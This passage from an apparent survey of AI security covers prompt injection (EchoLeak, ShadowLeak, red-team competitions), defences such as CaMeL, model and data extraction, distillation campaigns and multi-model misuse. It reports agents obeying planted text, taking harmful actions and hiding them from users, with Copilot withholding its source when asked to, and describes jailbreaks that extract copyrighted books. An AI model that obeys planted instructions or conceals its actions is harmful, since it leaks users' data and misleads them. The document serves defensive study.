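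Using an image instead of a link meant the victim no longer had to click, because browsers load images automatically. As another safeguard, the Copilot page could load images only from a list of approved sites, on the assumption that those sites would not forward requests. But the list included one of Microsoft's own Teams services, which would fetch material from any address it received, so it delivered the stolen data to the attacker's server.

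Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the email. The planted text included a request that the reader not mention the email, and Copilot did not name it.

Microsoft started work on a fix in the spring and finished it in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Stripping the links closes this one route, but the model is as easy to confuse as before. Keeping outside messages away removes the untrusted content altogether, but Copilot then can't answer questions about what a customer or supplier wrote.

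Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral describe as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" against a production system. Their description could therefore mislead readers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. The company still rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

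The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own computers and network might have found no trace of the theft.

### Two public competitions

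EchoLeak worked against one product. To compare models, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break the rules of simulated deployments, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for every type of violation.

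Attacks through planted material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the difference may be due to the scenarios in which they tried planted material, but a difference this large probably also reflects a real weakness to planted material.

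The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack caused a violation for 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks did so for nearly all behaviours on most models. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks that work. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

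A follow-up competition dealt only with planted text. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the rate was 4.8 per cent for those that call tools, 3.1 per cent for those that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. Not every model followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a rate of 16.2 per cent when it operated a computer.

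The two competitions calculated their success rates differently, so the fall from 27.1 per cent does not show progress. The first divided successes by sessions, which presumably often contained several attempts, and the second divided them by attempts. Dividing by attempts in both gives 3.4 per cent for the first and 3.2 per cent for the second. This comparison is still rough, because the first figure includes direct attacks and the second excludes most attacks that the user could have noticed.

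The exclusion lowers the official rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Opus 4.5 met the concealment criteria in only 24 per cent of the cases where it carried out the action, which implies that about 2 per cent of attempts led to the action, concealed or not. An unconcealed attack may still succeed in practice, because a user who reads that the agent has sent a payment can't necessarily get the money back.

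Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But the rates are too low in another respect, because they average over all participants, including beginners. The team later reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5. These worked on Opus again at least half the time, and on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A criminal would keep an attack that worked and send it to many people. Even if it succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, 10,000 emails would compromise about 50 agents, provided that every agent read its copy.

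### Training and filters

Developers can try to lower these rates by teaching the model to ignore planted instructions. For Gemini 2.5, DeepMind generated conversations in which planted text had fooled an earlier model, then trained the new model on responses to them that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's.

Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. They then ran their attack programs against Gemini 2.5, so that the attacks could adapt to it. In these tests, the attacker was trying to obtain a passport number.

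| Tool used to steal the data | Attack program | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training made Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, almost useless. TAP and Actor Critic use ordinary language, which is harder to tell from legitimate text. TAP remained nearly as effective as before with the calendar, a tool DeepMind had left out of the training data. Unlike many defences, the training caused no noticeable loss of performance on harmless tasks.

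A simple warning achieved more against TAP. When the researchers added an instruction after the retrieved material not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell to 6.2 per cent. The warning alone had held it to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. But an assistant under that instruction may also refuse to give a passport number to a travel agent when its owner asks it to. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning would work less well against more complex attacks than in their tests, which involve a single extra tool call. They tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

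OpenAI uses a similar cycle of attack and training for Atlas. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent, and let it try each planted text in a simulator before choosing one. The attacker sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it should be able to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The attacker found attacks that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained a new version against them and released it to all Atlas users. The company gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how much the training helped.

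Filters have the same limitation as Copilot's classifier. David C advises against relying on lists of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He thinks marking outside material as data is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but he warns companies about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Designs that separate commands from data

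The alternative is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger any harmful action.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models and an ordinary program to limit what injected instructions can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that a plumber has emailed. A planning model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program to find the message, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in the two values, but it can't call tools or add steps to the plan. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent won't do it, because the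 program has no step for forwarding mail.

An attacker could still put a false account number in the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the program that runs the plan checks these labels against written policies. One policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has approved. A number from a stranger's email would fail that check regardless of how the quarantined model interpreted it.

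*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests CaMeL against attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time with no defence and 25 per cent with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Ordinary policies lowered the rate only slightly, to 23.1 per cent. A strict version, which also tracked indirect influence, lowered it to zero. Untrusted data influences the program indirectly if, for example, it determines which of two steps the program takes without being passed to either. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a test.

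The researchers also had to extend CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through the answer on the screen, which policies that apply only to tool calls would not cover.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports similar results. CaMeL blocked every attack in the paper's tests when its policy checks were on, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model when they were off. Two more succeeded on a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, because the planning model had written a program that carried out whatever the file requested. Separating commands from data cannot fully solve this case, since the user has asked the agent to treat the data as commands. The paper finds that several independent designs fail on mostly the same few cases.

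Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with its policy checks on, though the paper was comparing CaMeL with its own design. Differences in the policies may explain part of the disagreement, since a stricter policy blocks more harmless actions as well as more attacks.

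CaMeL's extra computing is easier to measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. It also found that a filter that cleans retrieved material gave similar or better security while using about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent. That comparison rests on benchmark results, and other filters that did well on benchmarks have failed against attackers who adapt.

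Agents that operate a computer screen are a harder case because the planning model, which must not see anything untrusted, has to prepare in advance for every screen that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this raised output tokens about 35-fold across a set of tests, from about 13,000 to 456,000, and input tokens by about two-thirds. The additional models still cost only $5.40 for the whole set, or $11.57 with a further check for spoofed page elements.

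David C recommends a simpler rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because nobody outside the company may read its internal files. But it would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's offer with the department's budget when an employee asks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts that agents will lose some useful functions and suggests building them for particular jobs. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to provide reliable security guarantees.

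### Attacks in the wild

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Atlas resignation letter all came from security researchers or the developer. To find out what other people are doing, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to assess the pages it found, and had people check the results. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files on the reader's computer. Google judged these attempts crude and unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the number of cases, it's hard to tell how large the increase was.

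Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Of the 13 models the team tested, smaller ones reading pages as plain text followed the instructions most often, at most 8 per cent of the time. Keeping the page's structure lowered that rate, probably because the structure shows where a piece of text comes from.

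A few templates accounted for most of the cases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found shared templates and regards them as a sign of organised tooling. The people behind the tooling need not be criminals, since Google found one elaborate instruction that appeared to come from commercial software for improving a site's search ranking. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

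Criminals do attack AI systems by other means. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI servers that attackers found almost immediately. The attackers tried to run their work on the decoys at the owner's expense, and exploited software flaws, sometimes within a day of the flaws being published. These ordinary attacks on badly protected computers are little evidence about prompt injection, because somebody who targets a company's mailbox has no reason to contact a decoy server.

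The web scans would also miss the most worrying attacks. They cover only public pages, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email. Google searched for phrases such as those addressed to an AI, and the EchoLeak researchers deliberately avoided that kind of wording. There is therefore good evidence that planted instructions on the open web are mostly crude, but much weaker evidence that skilled attackers aren't using private channels.

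### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI, which sells a browser agent, compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C of the NCSC, which advises the public on security, reached much the same conclusion that month, writing that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In his view, training a model or marking the text adds only an approximate boundary between data and instructions.

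OpenAI and David C differ more on what to do about prompt injection. OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks early and training against them. It also asks users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks. This advice helps, but it leaves part of the defence to users, who bought the agent to avoid such work. David C puts the responsibility on designers, who should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

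CaMeL is compatible with both statements, because its guarantees concern what the system does after the model has been fooled. Those guarantees extend only as far as the written policies, and companies may not want to accept the inconvenience. SQL injection had a complete remedy, but few of the websites that relied on databases had applied it, so attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection.

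## Extraction: copying models and recovering data through ordinary queries

Extraction usually needs no victim, because the attacker is a customer who sends queries and keeps the answers. EchoLeak, by contrast, required emailing a victim and waiting for them to ask a question. The answers collected through extraction can reveal four kinds of secret, and designers rely on a different assumption to protect each one.

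| What the attacker wants | What the designer assumes | What the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | An answer carries information about the input, not about the model | Scores precise enough to calculate some or all of the parameters |
| Behaviour | Nobody can collect enough answers to reproduce the model's skills | Examples for training another model, a process known as distillation |
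| Training data | Refusals and filters stop the model from reciting what it has memorised | Long passages, almost word for word |
| Hidden instructions | Users see only the replies | The instructions, quoted or paraphrased |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two aims an attacker may have when copying a model. An attacker who wants accuracy will accept a copy that does as well as the original on some kind of task, even if it makes different mistakes. An attacker who wants fidelity needs a copy that gives the same output as the original for every input. Distillation can provide accuracy, but fidelity requires parameters much closer to the original's.

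### Calculating the parameters of a simple model

In 2016 several companies ran cloud services that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries about new cases. Some let the customer charge other people for the answers, which made sense only if those people couldn't copy the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned a precise confidence score with each answer, and that an attacker could use the scores to work out the model. (An API is an interface through which other people's programs send requests.)

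Their simplest target was logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of an outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan, as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))),

where x is a list of d inputs, w is a list of d weights, and β is a constant. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so each query gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 unknown parameters. With d + 1 random queries, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them.

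A hypothetical lender's model has two inputs, income and debt. It returns 26.9 per cent when both are 0, 73.1 per cent when income is 1 and debt is 0, and 1.8 per cent when income is 0 and debt is 1. For these queries, the left-hand side of the equation is −1, 1 and −4, so the constant is −1, the weight on income is 2, and the weight on debt is −3. After three queries, the attacker can calculate the lender's score for any borrower.

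On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied one logistic regression model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of branches, needed a different method because they have no equation to solve. The team used each confidence score as a label for the path an input had taken, then changed the inputs to find the other paths. Copying two trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML then charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand queries, so copying the larger tree would have cost about $20 at most. The team had trained the target models in its own accounts, so the results are evidence of what a paying customer could have done, not of actual thefts.

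Returning only the decision, such as "approve" or "refuse", makes a model harder to copy, but the protection is weak when queries are cheap. The attacker has to search for the boundary between the two decisions by changing the inputs little by little. Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, although some attacks took up to 100 times as many queries. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand, 100,000 queries cost $50.

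A copy of a spam or fraud detector also helps attackers evade the original, so keeping the detector's parameters secret protects it only if attackers can't recover them from its answers.

### The last layer of a language model

Nobody has copied a whole commercial language model this way. Earlier methods for recovering exact parameters worked on much smaller, simpler networks and required the attacker to make tiny changes to the inputs. Carlini and colleagues instead recovered one layer by working backward from the model's output.

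From a prompt p, a language model computes a list of h numbers, g(p), just before its last layer. Engineers call h the hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W with a row for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary, and it produces a score for every token:

z = W·g(p).

A further step converts these scores, known as logits, into a probability for each possible next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. In one of Meta's Llama models, for example, the last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores.

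So the scores can't vary freely. If a toy model had three tokens and a hidden dimension of two, every output would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Any two outputs that pointed in different directions would determine the plane, and every later output would be a combination of those two. In a real model, once you have h independent outputs, every later output is a combination of those h.

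An attacker can therefore send n random prompts and arrange the outputs as the columns of a matrix Q. Since Q = W·H, where H holds the model's hidden lists for those prompts, Q has at most h independent columns, and almost always exactly h once n exceeds h. Rounding errors make these columns hard to count directly, so the researchers calculated Q's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was accurate to within one dimension on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but whose outputs vary in only 757 directions.

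The same calculation gives W, but with its columns mixed together in a way the attacker can't undo. For the type of network used in language models, no attacker could recover W exactly from the outputs alone, because different versions of W can produce identical outputs if the earlier layers change to match.

No production service returned the scores of all tokens. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. Over many queries, the researchers could use this feature to move other tokens into the returned group and work out their original scores. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

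For less than $20, the team recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and the team estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped confirm that it worked, and the team then deleted the data.

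The last layer cannot replace the full model, since in the Llama example it would contain about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or less than 2 per cent. The hidden dimension is more informative, because it tends to increase with a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret. It was more surprising that an outsider could recover any exact parameters.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. They could do this because the attack depended on optional features, though the changes also made those features less useful to honest customers. The other forms of extraction need only the text of the answers, which a company can't remove from its product.

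### Books in the training data

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Commercial developers train their models to refuse such requests and may also filter the answers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and other researchers bypassed such measures with simple, repetitive prompts that made earlier versions of ChatGPT output training data word for word.

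Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 per cent of the next passage, they kept asking for more until the model refused or announced the end of the book, or until they reached the query limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues' program for sending random variations of a request until one works.

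The team then measured what share of the book appeared in the answers, counting only long, almost exact passages. The table gives the best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a single run on each model.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before it complied | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
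| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The team used different settings for each model and doesn't claim that these figures rank the models by risk. Still, Claude's result shows that an initial refusal does little to protect a book if the model keeps reciting once someone gets past it. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, which kept most of the book from being extracted.

*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, mainly ones that an open Llama model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10 per cent or less. They did extract almost the entire text of two copyrighted books and two older ones from Claude. They also had a copy of every book, so they could supply its real opening and check the result. Someone looking for a stranger's medical records could do neither. The study is strong evidence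 that commercial models can leak famous texts, but it provides much less evidence about private data.

An attacker gains little by extracting *Harry Potter*, which anyone can buy, but the consequences for the AI companies are more serious. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two US copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A German court has ruled that both the output and the memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright, though that ruling is under appeal. In such cases, it may matter whether extraction took a plain request or 5,179 jailbreak attempts.

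The team notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface, although the paper does not attribute this to the research. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

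Companies that build products on a language model usually write a system prompt, which contains instructions placed before the user's messages. A shop might use one to tell its chatbot which products to promote and which competitor never to mention. The model can repeat these instructions in a reply because it receives them and the customer's messages as one text, which also makes prompt injection possible. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists prompts among the components that researchers have stolen from language models, along with the decoding algorithm, which chooses each token from the model's probabilities.

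A chatbot can reveal its instructions without quoting them. A customer who finds that it will discuss every competitor but one can guess that the system prompt restricts discussion of that one. A supposedly leaked prompt is hard to authenticate, though, because a model may invent plausible instructions when asked for them. Operators would be wise to write system prompts as if customers will read them, and to keep passwords and discount codes elsewhere.

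Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies have become much more protective of this text. It can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes it useful for training another model. According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI research, Google showed users Gemini's reasoning but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation. The change made things harder for outside researchers, since some prominent early research on reasoning had used Gemini's.

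Some services return the model's hidden reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that outsiders could still recover the readable text. In a note on the research, Willison (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the affected companies.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. The attackers adapted to the defences, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

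A small success rate is more reassuring here than it was for jailbreaks, where a single success may be enough. Someone training a model needs many answers, and each failure means another attempt. If the test's figures are the chance of success on each attempt, collecting a million pieces of reasoning would take about 1.9 million attempts against the old safeguards and 500 million against the new ones.

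### The distillation campaigns of 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. In February 2026, three American companies said that competitors were using distillation to copy their models without permission. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that it had earlier accused of obtaining its models' hidden reasoning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which says that Chinese companies were getting around OpenAI's restrictions through "third-party routers" and unauthorised resellers. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports that Google complained the same month of "commercially motivated" attempts to clone Gemini with as many as 100,000 queries.

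Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In it, Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures and the evidence in the table are Anthropic's own.

| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
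|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
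| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, but it published no records that outsiders could check and quoted no reply from the accused companies. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

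In October, Anthropic repeated an accusation from its September threat report that another Chinese company, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had distilled the cyberattack skills of leading American models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Zhipu did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

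Tangermann and Computer Weekly both point out that the American companies are themselves accused of taking other people's data to train their models. The near-complete books that researchers extracted from Claude lend this criticism some support. But the criticism concerns who has the right to complain, not whether the campaigns took place or how to stop them.

### Why limits on each account don't work

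A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given time. It rests on the assumption that an attacker has at most a few accounts. An attacker who needs Q answers within T days, under a limit of q queries per account per day, needs Q / (qT) accounts. Halving the limit only doubles the number of accounts needed, and it inconveniences every heavy user.

Each account may have had to do little, since Anthropic's figures of 16.5 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts average out to about 690 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts lasted, but over 90 days that would be fewer than eight exchanges a day, which is modest use for a programmer. Use per account varied widely, though, as Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges.

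Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Some accounts reached Claude through third-party cloud platforms instead of directly through Anthropic.

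Filters that judge the content of a request don't help much either. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that any business might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all target the same narrow skill, and Anthropic can discover this only by linking the accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports an even harder case, in which somebody passed queries meant for Moonshot's Kimi models on to Claude. Those queries presumably came from people who wanted answers, so their wording would have looked like normal use.

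Bans and identity checks still raise the price. If each exchange costs c, a new account costs a, and an account survives for k exchanges before a ban, then the total cost of a campaign is

Q(c + a/k).

If an attacker paid 1 cent per exchange and $2 per account (both invented prices), and each account was banned after 690 exchanges, ten million exchanges would cost about $129,000. Banning accounts after 50 exchanges would raise that to $500,000. If stricter identity checks also raised the price of an account to $50, the total would be $10.1 million. Early bans and expensive accounts therefore work far better together than either does alone. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often.

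By October, Anthropic had added controls on moving reasoning data between accounts and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and limited the usage of persistent offenders. It estimates that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens, and says that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. Distillers pay for access, and according to The Tribune, Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue.

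The estimate can include only the distillation that Anthropic knows about. If some distillers use a method it can't detect, the true fall is smaller. The figure also measures reasoning, and a distiller can still train a model on Claude's ordinary answers.

### How much distillation transfers

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1 per cent of the total, and the count doesn't show how much they improved its models. OpenAI's letter describes Chinese companies combining distillation with their own data cleaning and further training, which makes the contribution of distillation harder to isolate.

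There is better evidence that the companies valued the answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Tribune reports that a US centre assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the most capable of computer attacks among models whose parameters anyone can download. That assessment does not measure how much of the model's skill came from Claude or any other American model.

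To measure the copied answers' contribution properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, but OpenAI has studied a related question by training several "student" models from the same pretrained model. Some students learn from what users can normally see, which is answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use, while others also learn from the original model's exact reasoning. This comparison can measure how much hiding the reasoning protects a model's computer-attack skills from being copied, but not how much DeepSeek or MiniMax gained.

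OpenAI's reason for the study is that its models help customers write and defend software, and a student model trained on enough of those harmless answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. Even if the original model refused every request to break into a computer and its safeguards blocked every jailbreak, its ordinary answers could still help train a model without those safeguards.

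## Misuse spread over accounts, conversations and models

Attackers can also misuse harmless answers without training a model on them. In a decomposition attack, they split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary, then combine the answers.

These attacks exploit safeguards that check one conversation at a time. Suppose a fraudster plans to write to pensioners, posing as their bank. In one conversation he asks a chatbot to summarise the style of the bank's published letters, in another to draft a polite notice about a change of account number, and in a third to write a program that fits names and addresses into a template. The bank's staff might make all three requests. A classifier that labelled every conversation correctly would still miss the fraud, because no single conversation contains it.

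*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this kind of attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, since the model has no reason to refuse any of the requests. The paper also assumes that the attacker can't do the task without a strong model. A fraudster who could easily write the letter and the program himself would save some time by using the model but gain no new ability.

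### Combining a model that refuses with one that complies

Some steps in a project are plainly harmful however the attacker words them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can give those steps to a different model. The attacker uses a capable commercial model for the difficult but harmless work and a weaker model with poor refusal training for the easy but harmful work.

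They describe the attacker as a function a that chooses the next prompt and the model to send it to:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ).

M is the set of models the attacker can use, τ is the record of all earlier prompts and answers, and r is a test that equals 1 when an output does what the attacker wants. On turn n the attacker sends prompt xₙ to model mₙ and wins if r(mₙ(xₙ)) = 1. A developer that tests only its own model covers the case where M contains only that model.

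The team tried four tasks. For two of them, writing programs with a deliberate security flaw and making explicit images, a person divided the work. The capable model produced a harmless program or picture, and the weaker model altered it. For the other two, writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weaker model proposed three harmless tasks related to the real one, the capable model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as a guide.

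The table gives success rates for the first three of these tasks. If the team tested a single model both with a direct request and with the work divided into steps, the table shows the higher rate.

| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
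| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 4% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |

Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet refused at least 96 per cent of the hacking tasks, while the Mistral models answered 99 per cent of them but usually got them wrong. The tweets were meant to lower someone's opinion of a politician, and GPT-4 simulated the readers. Combining models improved results by 5 per cent when the tweets had to persuade one simulated reader and by 33 per cent when they had to persuade two at once. This is the weakest of the four results because no real person read the tweets.

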